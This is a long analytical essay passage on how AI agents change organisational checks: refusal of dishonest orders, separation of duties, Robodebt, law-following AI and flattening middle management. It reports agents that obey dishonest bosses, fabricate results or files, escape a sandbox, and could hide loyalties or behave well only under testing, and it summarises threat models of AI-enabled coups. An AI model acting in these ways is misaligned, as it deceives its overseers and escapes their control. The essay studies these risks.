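Employers would struggle to rely on the strict ban. It worked because it named the exact form of cheating, but an employer can't list every dishonest thing a manager might ask for. A clerk doesn't need a rule about die rolls to know that lying about them is wrong. A dishonest manager who controls the AI agent's instructions can also delete the ban.

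The four models are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Two later studies tested related behavior without repeating these experiments:

- Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. Instead of admitting that they could not do what the user wanted, agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files. Instructions to stop had only a limited effect.
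- *Trilemma* (2026) tested newer agents in ordinary office situations with little pressure to cheat. They made false statements anyway, although outright fabrications were rare.

The two studies suggest that an employer who relies on an AI agent to report wrongdoing can't assume that the agent's reports are true. Neither study shows how often a current model would obey a dishonest boss.

*Trilemma* also cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents broke out of the isolated environment meant to contain them. The agents then refused to email a real person because that was "likely unwanted contact or social engineering". An AI agent's refusals can therefore be real but badly matched to what its owner cares about.

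### Separation of duties when one system does both jobs

Besides relying on people's willingness to refuse, organizations use separation of duties, the rule that no single person can both start and approve a sensitive action. In a payroll office, one clerk might add new employees and another might approve the payments. To pay someone who doesn't exist, the first clerk has to deceive the second or persuade them to join in.

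If an employer lets one AI agent both create employee records and approve payments, this protection disappears. Anyone who can get the agent to create a false employee can also get it to approve the payment. Using two agents may not help if both run the same model with similar instructions, because the input that led the first to create the employee may also lead the second to approve the payment (a common-mode failure). The records would still show two accounts, and an auditor would still see two approvals.

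The compliance rates from the experiments give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a fraud needs two agents to comply:

| Chance that each complies | Both comply if they decide independently | Both comply if they always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (people, low end) | 6% | 25% |
| 40% (people, high end) | 16% | 40% |
| 60% (AI agents, low end) | 36% | 60% |
| 95% (AI agents, high end) | 90% | 95% |

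Two people who decide independently would stop most of these frauds, while two highly compliant AI agents would stop few, even if they also decided independently. Real pairs would fall between the last two columns. Clerks who have worked together for years may well decide alike.

Separation of duties also has to cover whoever controls the agents. If one administrator can rewrite the instructions of both the agent that creates employees and the agent that approves payments, that person can do both jobs, even if each agent has permission to do only one. An employer could put different departments in control of the two agents and use ordinary software to block any payment that lacks a signed contract.

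### What Robodebt's officers had checked

The Australian government removed case-by-case checks by staff in its Robodebt scheme, which began with trials in 2015 and was closed by the government in 2020. The scheme used simple automated rules, not modern AI, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits because they had under-reported their wages.

Benefits depended on what someone earned in each two-week period, but the tax office had only totals for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly. For example, a student might earn $26,000 between July and December, then have no wages and live on benefits from January to June. Robodebt would average this to $1,000 for each of the tax year's 26 two-week periods. It would then treat the student as having failed to report $1,000 in every period on benefits, although the student had correctly reported no earnings.

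The government had compared tax and benefit records before, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains what changed:

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 files a year, chosen as the likeliest and largest overpayments | 20,000 notices a week from September 2016 |
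| Who looked for evidence | A compliance officer, who read the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient, usually online |
| Employers' records | The officer could require detailed pay information | The software could use the tax office's figure without confirmation |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, if the recipient gave no acceptable alternative |
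| Period | Reviews each year | Several past years at once |

The new rate was about 52 times the old one, so an office that checked each file as before would have needed about 52 times as many officers. The need for human work had therefore limited how many people the government could pursue, whether or not any officer refused an order. Köbis and colleagues make a similar point about AI. Even if people are no more dishonest when they delegate to a machine, they may delegate more often, and that alone would increase wrongdoing.

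The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, wanted to keep staff out of it. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Its 2015 trials had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

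The department could have known that many of these debts would be wrong. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were. The Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

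The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. It saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it back, a net cost of A$565 million.

### Staff objected, and the scheme continued

Public servants raised concerns about Robodebt at every stage. In 2014, an assistant director in the compliance branch had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In 2017, Colleen Taylor, who worked for the benefits service Centrelink, told the department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". A minister later quoted her in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor was one of several public servants who told the Royal Commission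 that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. The staff union also wrote to ministers and executives but got little meaningful response.

Robodebt also made informal checks harder, because a reviewer who can't see the basis for a figure has little to question. Luke Baker, an officer who reviewed disputed debts, testified that the debt team used to supply something to explain each debt, and that this was missing under the scheme (The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*).

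Before Robodebt, an officer who doubted a debt could look for better evidence before raising it. Once the software raised debts by itself, an officer's doubts no longer prevented a debt from being raised. Officers who objected had to write to a manager, who could ignore them. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that a later inquiry into officials' conduct blamed intimidating senior leaders for a culture that discouraged criticism.

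Keeping the officers would not necessarily have prevented the harm. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures to raise debts when people did not reply. Robodebt removed the officers and also dropped the requirement to find evidence, and the manual version suggests that the requirement mattered at least as much as the officers. Software could have enforced it by blocking each debt until someone had supplied records for each two-week period.

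Lawyers and watchdogs also failed to stop the scheme. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Officials then removed averaging from the description sent to Cabinet. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the department first withheld that advice and then gave a false explanation of it. A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, but Human Services neither appealed nor changed its practice. Another Social Services employee, Kristin Lumley, pressed for outside legal advice. The department obtained a draft in August 2018 but never had it finalized.

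Averaging stopped in November 2019, after a welfare recipient had taken the government to court and the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had concluded that averaging was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the remaining four of corrupt conduct.

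The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consult frontline staff when it designs new programs and give them a better way to send feedback. It also recommended an independent body to audit automated decisions and a clear way for people to have such decisions reviewed. The proposed auditor matters most for the refusal argument, because objections could then be raised with someone other than the managers who had ignored them.

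### Could a leader do without soldiers and civil servants?

The same argument applies to whole governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group or even one person seize power in an established democracy. The summary points out that even dictators depend on other people today. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to take part.

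Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI systems that are loyal to one leader.
- Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until that person needs them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning, persuasion, weapons development or cyberattacks.

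They recommend that AI companies make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. Using several suppliers applies separation of duties on a national scale, but as in a payroll office, the safeguard is weak if all the suppliers' systems obey the same kinds of order.

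The argument depends on AI doing most of the work that a coup requires. If a leader still needs thousands of people to guard buildings, run power stations and move supplies, those people can refuse. The leader also has to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that an attempted coup would make it easy for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use people to control them at the same time. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it would make a coup attempt by a reckless one more dangerous.

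Robodebt is only weak evidence about coups. It shows that a government can continue an unlawful scheme over its own employees' objections, at least while officials can claim the scheme is lawful. Soldiers ordered to arrest the legislature would have much less doubt that they were breaking the law.

### AI agents that refuse to break the law

If the danger is that AI agents obey illegal orders, one remedy is to build agents that refuse them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve the people they work for only within the law, especially when they work for a government. It defines AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives the same definition. A law-following agent would refuse an order to pay a fake employee, as an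 honest clerk would.

Training a model to refuse is only part of the proposal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before governments give agents any official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. The experiments with dishonest requests are a simple version of such a test, which the four models would have failed.

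An early objection in the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, a forum post that introduced the idea, was that designers should concentrate on making AI do what people want, because such an AI would follow obviously good laws anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. The refusal argument is a stronger reply, because an AI that does what its boss wants is a problem when the boss wants something illegal, and the law gives the AI a standard that the boss did not choose.

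O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognizes some entities that have no legal personality, so the legal part of the proposal may be workable. The technical part is harder, because an agent might obey the law during tests and stop when oversight weakens. Testing alone can't rule this out, which is a reason to keep monitoring an agent after it starts work.

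An agent running Robodebt would also have had to choose between its own reading of the law and official legal advice. The legislation based benefits on actual income in each two-week period, so an agent that had read it might have refused to average income. But in 2017 a government lawyer advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and in April that year the Ombudsman accepted in a report that the scheme was lawful. An agent that deferred to official legal advice would have sent out the debts. One that trusted its own reading would have been right, but few governments would want software to overrule their lawyers whenever it disagreed. A reasonable compromise might be for the agent to stop and refer the question to a court or another independent body.

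A law-following agent also won't refuse an order that is harmful but legal. A human clerk might, although a clerk might equally refuse a lawful order out of prejudice. A government that controls the legislature can change the law, but the agent's refusal would still have some value, because the government would have to make the change in public. Robodebt's officials avoided a public change in 2015 when they told Cabinet that no new legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission thought a law allowing averaging would have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

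### Human gatekeepers are not a high standard

Human intermediaries often obey, too. In the delegation experiments, people did as they were told for a few cents in at least a quarter of the cases where they were asked to cheat fully. Several officials in the Robodebt case helped hide the problem.

Gatekeepers can also misuse their position, like the telephone operator who supposedly diverted Almon Strowger's calls or the receptionists whose prejudices gave patients some reason to distrust them. A clerk who can block an improper payment can also demand a bribe to let a proper one through. Software has no use for money, but the person who configures it could still take a bribe.

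An AI agent that refused reliably would have advantages over such people. It has no job to lose, so an executive couldn't intimidate it into silence. It could apply the same rule to every applicant, and auditors could test this with thousands of invented cases, which nobody can do with a receptionist. It would also leave a record. Social Services and Human Services held early meetings about Robodebt without an agenda or minutes, and Human Services paid consultants for a critical report that it never formally received. If an AI agent had handled this work and logged every instruction, investigators would have known who asked for what. Köbis and colleagues also mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

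The log has to come from a separate system, because the agents that Guo and colleagues tested sometimes fabricated files. Someone outside the chain of command also has to read it. Much of the evidence against Robodebt was in departmental emails for years before the Royal Commission asked for them.

Consistency also has a drawback, because an agent that wrongly accepts one kind of dishonest request may accept it every time, in every office that uses the same model. A manager can also keep trying. A clerk who has refused to add a false employee will be suspicious when the manager comes back with a better story, but an AI agent that starts each conversation afresh won't remember the earlier attempt. If the agent refuses 95 percent of such requests and each new wording has an independent chance of success, a manager who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through (1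 − 0.95²⁰). An agent that alerted an auditor after the first refusal would make this much riskier for the manager, provided the manager could not switch off the alert.

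## Can AI do the coordinating that middle managers do?

Middle managers pass goals down from executives to teams and problems back up. They also fit the teams' work together, which is articulation work on a larger scale. Suppose a supplier tells an engineer on Monday that a part will be three weeks late. The engineer tells a manager, the manager mentions it to a director on Wednesday, and the sales team hears on Friday, after promising a customer the old date. An AI system with access to the engineer's messages could have warned the sales team on Monday.

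Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board, think that companies no longer need a permanent layer of middle managers. They argue in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* that hierarchies exist mainly to route information. They start with the Roman army, where each group of eight soldiers had a leader, ten groups made a century, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. They write that one leader can effectively manage only three to eight people, so a large organization needs many layers, and each layer slows information down.

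Layers of management can also lose information. If each person who relays a message keeps 90 percent of the details that matter, 81 percent are left after two relays and 59 percent after five. The 90 percent is invented, but many people have heard a senior executive describe their project with important details missing.

Dorsey and Botha want to replace the relays with a "world model", a continuously updated picture of what the company is building, what is stuck and where its resources are. Block's staff work remotely, so most of their work leaves a record, such as a message, document or code. AI can combine these records and answer anyone's questions about them. Employees would have one of three roles. Individual contributors build and operate things. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem, such as why one type of merchant keeps leaving, and can pull people from other teams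 to solve it. Player-coaches do the same work as their colleagues while helping them get better at it.

In Sequoia's podcast episode *Jack Dorsey*, both men said they expect AI to carry the information that managers used to carry, while people still set goals, make ethical decisions and coach. They disagreed when the host suggested that AI would make most of the decisions in such a company.

### A forecast from 1958

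People had similar expectations of much earlier computers. In *Management in the 1980's* (1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast that computers would let top managers take back decisions they had left to middle managers. They also expected many middle-management jobs to become more routine and lose status and pay, while a few would move up into top management.

Instead, the number of executives, administrators and managers in the United States nearly doubled between 1983 and 2002, according to official figures, which also imply that their share of employment rose from about 11 to 15 percent. This group is much broader than middle management, so its growth could hide a decline in middle managers, but the figures show no sign of a general decline in managers.

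*The Flattening Firm* (Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, 2006) found that at more than 300 large American companies, the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose between 1986 and the late 1990s, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. So a company can become flatter while the economy as a whole employs more managers. The trend doesn't show that computers caused the change, since companies were also responding to competition and shareholder pressure.

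Computers can also move decisions up or down a company's hierarchy. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, cites research which found that information technology decentralizes companies and communication technology centralizes them. A database can let a branch employee solve a problem alone, while email makes it easier to ask head office. AI both provides information and helps people communicate, so we can't tell from past experience which effect will be stronger.

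More recent evidence fits the 1958 forecast better. Farach also cites a 2025 study of more than 3,100 American public companies, which reduced their management layers after adopting AI, and a 2023 study in which companies that invested in AI ended up with a smaller share of mid-level and senior employees. But the companies that adopt AI may also be the ones most determined to cut costs. Munis (2026) notes that companies had been cutting middle management for years before Dorsey predicted it would disappear.

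### Block's layoffs

In February 2026, Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. Dorsey told shareholders that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026). The essay on hierarchy followed a few weeks later.

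It is hard to tell how much of this was about AI. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). In a post quoted in DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*, Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because he had built separate organizations for its two main products, Square and Cash App, but said the company had corrected this in mid-2024. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, also denied that the cuts were "about bloat" (Fortune, 2026). Still, two parallel organizations are likely to have more managers than one, and a company could remove the extras without AI.

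Block's leaders point to gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. Much of that increase would come from having fewer employees. Cutting staff from 10,000 to 6,000 with no change in gross profit would raise the figure to $1.67 million.

Block has kept growing since it laid off 4,000 people. In August, Dorsey said the company was developing and releasing products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Third-quarter gross profit was $3.24 billion, up 22 percent from a year earlier, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert that relies partly on reporting by Business Insider. But these results cover less than a year, and the loss of an informal check may do no harm until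 something goes wrong. They also cover the whole company, so they don't show how many of the people who left were managers, or whether AI took over their coordinating.

Block continued its reorganization in July by releasing Buzz, a shared workspace where AI agents have their own identities and the software logs everything they do (PYMNTS, *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*, 2026). By October, Ahuja had heard of a couple of companies putting AI agents on their organization charts and expected more to follow (Rogelberg, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, 2026).

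Block then cut more jobs in November, in areas including customer operations and risk operations, Baller Alert reports. Block told staff about "better tools to handle routine tasks" and changes to reporting lines, but didn't mention AI specifically. In February, Dorsey had defended a single large cut, arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The new cuts make it harder to treat February's layoffs as a clean experiment, though they don't show that the world model failed.

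Other companies have tried to manage without a hierarchy, and most have gone back. Dorsey and Botha mention that the music service Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, and that the shoe retailer Zappos lost many employees after it abolished management titles. The podcast's host, Brian Halligan, got rid of organization charts and job titles at the software company HubSpot and restored them after about nine months. Dorsey and Botha argue that these companies lacked technology that could do the coordinating. They may be right, and Block is testing the idea. They concede that parts of the plan "will likely break before they work".

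### How many people can report to one manager?

Dorsey said on the podcast that at most five people stood between him and any other employee. He wanted to reduce this to two or three within the year, and ideally to zero, with all 6,000 employees reporting to him. The table shows roughly what each target requires if every manager has the same number of direct reports:

| People between Dorsey and the furthest employee | Direct reports per manager | Managers needed below Dorsey |
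|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 700 |
| 2 | 18 | 340 |
| 0 | 6,000 | 0 |

Real teams are uneven, and five was the maximum at Block, so its managers probably have more than four direct reports on average. But the table shows that the targets differ greatly. Reaching three would require teams barely larger than the eight that Dorsey and Botha consider manageable without AI, so any company might do it by ordinary reorganization. Reaching two would require teams of about 18, which is a much better test of whether AI can help.

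Farach's model gives a reason to doubt that teams can keep growing. Each employee takes up some of a manager's time, and AI can reduce the routine part, such as collecting updates. Some decisions still need a person, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. Let *c*₀ be the share of a manager's time that each employee takes without AI, and *f* the share that AI can't remove. With an amount *K* of AI, whose effectiveness is *γ*, each employee takes

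*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*)

and the manager can handle 1/*c* employees. As *K* grows, *c* falls toward *f*, so the limit is 1/*f*. Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and spends five of them on each of eight people. If two of those five hours involve decisions that AI can't take over, no amount of AI will let the manager handle more than 20 people. A chief executive with 6,000 direct reports would have 24 seconds a week for each.

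Farach assumed that such a minimum exists and did not measure it, so we can't tell from the model whether the right number is 20 or 200. If AI could eventually make all of these decisions acceptably, there would be no limit. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) also reaches a conditional result. In its model, AI makes a flatter company cheaper only if removing a layer doesn't raise the company's total costs, including the risk of errors, legal breaches and damage to its reputation.

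Dorsey's answer to the 24 seconds is that player-coaches would still look after people. He expects coaching to become an assignment rather than a reporting line. The organization chart could then show no managers while coaches still spent hours each week on what managers used to do. Measuring whether AI has replaced middle managers therefore requires counting the hours people spend managing as well as the job titles.

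### Why replacing the middle of a chain can backfire

Information also passes between colleagues when they can see whether the person before them has done their part. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine which member of a team an employer should replace with AI when people work in sequence. The "middle" worker is the one in the middle of that sequence, who could be a manager or, for example, a payroll clerk.

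In the model, workers decide one after another whether to make an effort or shirk. Each can see whether the person just before them did the work. The employer sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and pays each worker a bonus if it does. Effort is worth more when others also work, so a worker who sees a colleague shirk has less reason to make an effort.

Suppose there are three workers, and doing the work costs each of them the equivalent of $84 in time and trouble. The project has an 80 percent chance of success if all three work, 40 percent if two do, 20 percent if one does and 10 percent if nobody does. (The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.) If the first worker shirks, the second sees it and shirks too, and then so does the third. The chance of success falls from 80 to 10 percent. The first worker will therefore make an effort for a bonus of $120,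 since 70 percent of $120 is $84. In general:

bonus needed = cost of effort / (chance of success if everyone works − chance if this worker shirks)

The last worker needs a larger bonus, $210. No one works afterwards who could react to shirking, so it cuts the chance of success only to 40 percent.

Now the employer replaces one worker with an AI agent, which always does its task and also costs $84. If the AI takes the middle position, the first worker can shirk without setting off the chain. The AI works anyway, the last worker sees a finished task and carries on, and the project still has a 40 percent chance. The first worker's bonus must therefore rise from $120 to $210. The results for each choice are:

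| Position the AI takes | First worker's bonus | Middle worker's bonus | Last worker's bonus | Employer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $140 | $210 | $376 |
| First | – | $140 | $210 | $364 |
| Middle | $210 | – | $210 | $420 |
| Last | $140 | $210 | – | $364 |
| First or last, with equal chance | $140 | $168 | $210 | $358 |

Replacing the middle worker costs more than using no AI at all, even though the AI never shirks and costs no more than a person's effort. Replacing a worker at either end leaves the other two next to each other, so they can still react to one another. The cheapest choice in the table is to keep the workers uncertain about which of them the AI has replaced. Cheng and colleagues prove that some randomness is always best in their model and that, with three workers, the employer should never replace the middle one.

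In their model, Cheng and colleagues assume that the AI is exactly as good as a person, that the employer can replace only one worker, and that workers can't tell whether the previous task came from a person or the AI. They also assume that nobody makes honest mistakes and the only problem is getting people to try. Most importantly, they assume the employer can't see who did what. A company that recorded everyone's work as thoroughly as Dorsey wants to might spot a shirker directly and not need the chain, although a record of activity doesn't always reveal effort. Cheng and colleagues did not test the model on real teams.

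Two extensions make the analysis more relevant to managers. In the first, one central worker connects all the others, as a team leader might, and the employer should again avoid replacing that person. In the second, the employer can choose how the AI behaves and would prefer one that sometimes shirks. In an office, this suggests building an agent that stops when it receives unfinished work instead of quietly making up for it, so that the people downstream find out.

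### When software assigns the work

Some workplaces already use software to do part of a manager's job. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (*From Tool to Agent*, 2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the researchers call management: two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. The management group's systems drew up schedules, allocated resources or recommended what to do.

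In all five cases, following the system became the default and departing from it took effort. The recruiting director said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At the chain, someone came in to check whether the crew were following the system, and one crew member said they would comply for a while and then go back to doing what they wanted. The supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

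The crew member also wanted to know why the system kept sending the same colleague to the same station. Perhaps it was choosing the fastest person, but nobody could tell. Workers could previously ask a manager such questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how things worked through these conversations. They had fewer of them once the software assigned the work.

Bank staff had a different problem because software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers without knowing the reasons. The bank had kept them as intermediaries but removed most of their power to correct mistakes. Two branch managers described bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters, where they thought the software had failed to account for something important but they had little means of getting it considered.

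Five people are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. Scheduling software is also much simpler than the world model Block has in mind, which employees could question in ordinary language. A system that explained why it had assigned a station, and could change the assignment when given a good reason, would solve some of the problems the crew described. Human managers can be just as opaque, and people often have to justify disobeying them too.

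In six workshops, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, asked 13 managers and 10 workers to imagine AI agents that copied a particular manager's style and decisions. Participants thought such agents could help by attending meetings, carrying information between levels and doing routine tasks. They worried about who would be accountable, whether they could trust what the agent said, and whether they would have less informal contact. Because the scenarios were imagined, these findings show what people expect, not what would happen. Lee and colleagues cite research with a similar result: workers accepted agents that supplemented a manager's communication but rejected them as substitutes.

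### What routing leaves out

Better information doesn't settle a disagreement about goals. Suppose one person at Block is responsible for keeping merchants and another for reducing loan losses. Both have the authority to pull in the same three engineers, and easier loans would help the first goal while hurting the second. A world model could show both of them exactly what the engineers are doing and estimate how each choice would affect merchants and loan losses. Someone still has to decide which goal matters more this month and persuade the person who loses out to cooperate. Dorsey and Botha leave priorities to the people who own each problem, but don't explain what happens when two of them compete for the same resources. If every such dispute goes to the chief executive, who has only 24 seconds per employee, he will quickly run out of time.

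Managers also vouch for people. When a junior analyst doubts a forecast, a manager who has worked with the analyst for years can tell another department to take the doubt seriously. The department listens partly because the manager will look foolish if the analyst is wrong. AI could supply the analyst's record of past forecasts, which might be fairer to someone whose manager dislikes them. But a new employee has no record, and an AI system has no reputation to risk. Dorsey and Botha list "trust dynamics" among the things their model can't perceive and people must handle.

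AI might do better than managers at passing bad news upward. Managers often soften it because they may get the blame. The executives of Canada's Phoenix payroll project, for example, kept reporting good progress. With an AI system that had access to the project's files, the officials above them could have asked which functions had failed their tests and whether anyone had retested them.

However, the system could report bad news only if someone had recorded it. The prescription clerk who noticed addictive drugs on the repeat list never raised the issue, and officials kept no minutes of early meetings about Robodebt. A good manager sometimes learns about a problem because an employee trusts them enough to mention it privately, before there is any proof. Dorsey wants everyone at Block, including the board, to be able to query the company's records. An engineer with a half-formed worry about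 a colleague's work might then be more careful about what they put in writing.

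## What new work does AI create, and who does it?

A company that hands work to AI still needs people to manage the AI. Suppose an AI system takes over processing supplier invoices from a clerk. Some of the clerk's work disappears and some passes to other people, as typing passed from secretaries to managers. But people also have to instruct the system, check its output, fix its failures and handle the cases it can't. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, warns that giving a task to AI can create new sub-tasks for people.

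Offices differ, but these are the likely answers to who does this displaced work and whether anyone counts it:

| Kind of work | Example | Who is likely to do it | Does anyone count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the system | Writing down which invoices need a manager's approval, and changing this when the rules change | Technical staff and the people who know the process | The first setup may have a budget, but later changes rarely do |
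| Checking its output | Comparing proposed payments with the invoices | Whoever approves the payments | The software records approvals but not how long they took |
| Repairing failures | Recovering money from a supplier that the company paid twice | Whoever finds the mistake, perhaps in another department | Seldom as a cost of AI |
| Handling cases it passes on | Phoning a supplier about a missing page | The remaining clerks, or managers if no clerks remain | Often the number of cases, less often the hours |

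### Where Danish workers' saved time went

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence on these tasks. It surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations, including office clerks, accountants and customer support specialists, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours.

*Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated that chatbots saved an average of 3 percent of work time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Among chatbot users, 85 percent spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks.

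Some of those other tasks existed only because of AI. About 8 percent of users had new tasks where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and the share was roughly twice as high where the employer promoted them. Generating content, such as drafts and ideas, accounted for 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks. Reviewing AI output or making sure its use complied with rules accounted for 35 percent, and fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use, accounted for about 26 percent. The last two categories made up more than half of the new tasks, but these shares don't measure how many hours each took.

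AI also created work for people who had never used it. Four percent of non-users reported extra work because of chatbots, and among teachers the figure was 10 percent, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. A survey that asked only users how much time they saved would not measure this work.

None of this changed average pay or recorded hours by much. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent after two years. But recorded hours may not include unpaid evening work, and the study covers chatbots rather than the agents companies use now.

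### When colleagues start doing each other's jobs

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye looked for changes that hours worked don't measure. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025, observing its offices two days a week and conducting about forty interviews. They published the results in 2026 in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

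Employees took on tasks that other people used to do. Product managers and designers started writing code with AI, which engineers then had to review and correct. Engineers gave much of this help in chat messages or at someone's desk, so it wasn't counted in anyone's workload. People also sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving for the day, and kept several tasks going at once.

A designer who can build a working prototype may save the engineers a week. The study had no comparison group, and a technology company with enthusiastic staff is probably an extreme case. The study shows how AI can increase work, but not how often this happens.

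The larger datasets are less informative about causes. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analyzed data on 9,140 workers and found workday spans up to 90 minutes longer among AI users. A workday span runs from the first activity to the last, so it can include a long dinner break. Busy people may also be more likely to use AI. In KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says*, tech workers blamed AI for more work and stress, but workers whose colleagues had just lost their jobs would have trouble separating the effects of AI from those of the job losses.

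### Work that only looks finished

Generating a report with AI takes a few minutes, and if it makes no sense, the person who receives it has to work out what the sender meant. The coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford University laboratory call such output "workslop" and surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about it. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 percent had received workslop in the past month, and that they spent 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each incident. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, most of it came from coworkers, but staff sent 18 percent of it to their managers.

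BetterUp estimates the cost to a company of 10,000 people at $9 million a year, or $186 a month for each of the 4,000 affected employees. But poor work takes time to deal with even when it was made without AI. The accounting publication AB magazine quotes one of the researchers as saying that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If the $9 million covers the full two hours, AI accounts for about a sixth of it, or $1.5 million.

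Even that relies on people's guesses about how long things took and whether a colleague used AI. But the survey is useful for showing who loses time. The sender saves time and can truthfully say so, while the two hours the recipient spends look like ordinary work.

### Do AI scribes give doctors their evenings back?

Researchers have tested AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the consultation, more rigorously than most office AI. Medical records software logs when doctors work on their notes, so researchers can measure evening work, or "pajama time", without asking doctors about it.

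*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes one study that compared 99 clinicians using an AI scribe with similar colleagues. Documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but after-hours time in the records system rose significantly. The study was not randomized, so the clinicians who used the scribe may have differed from the others in ways that affected their after-hours work.

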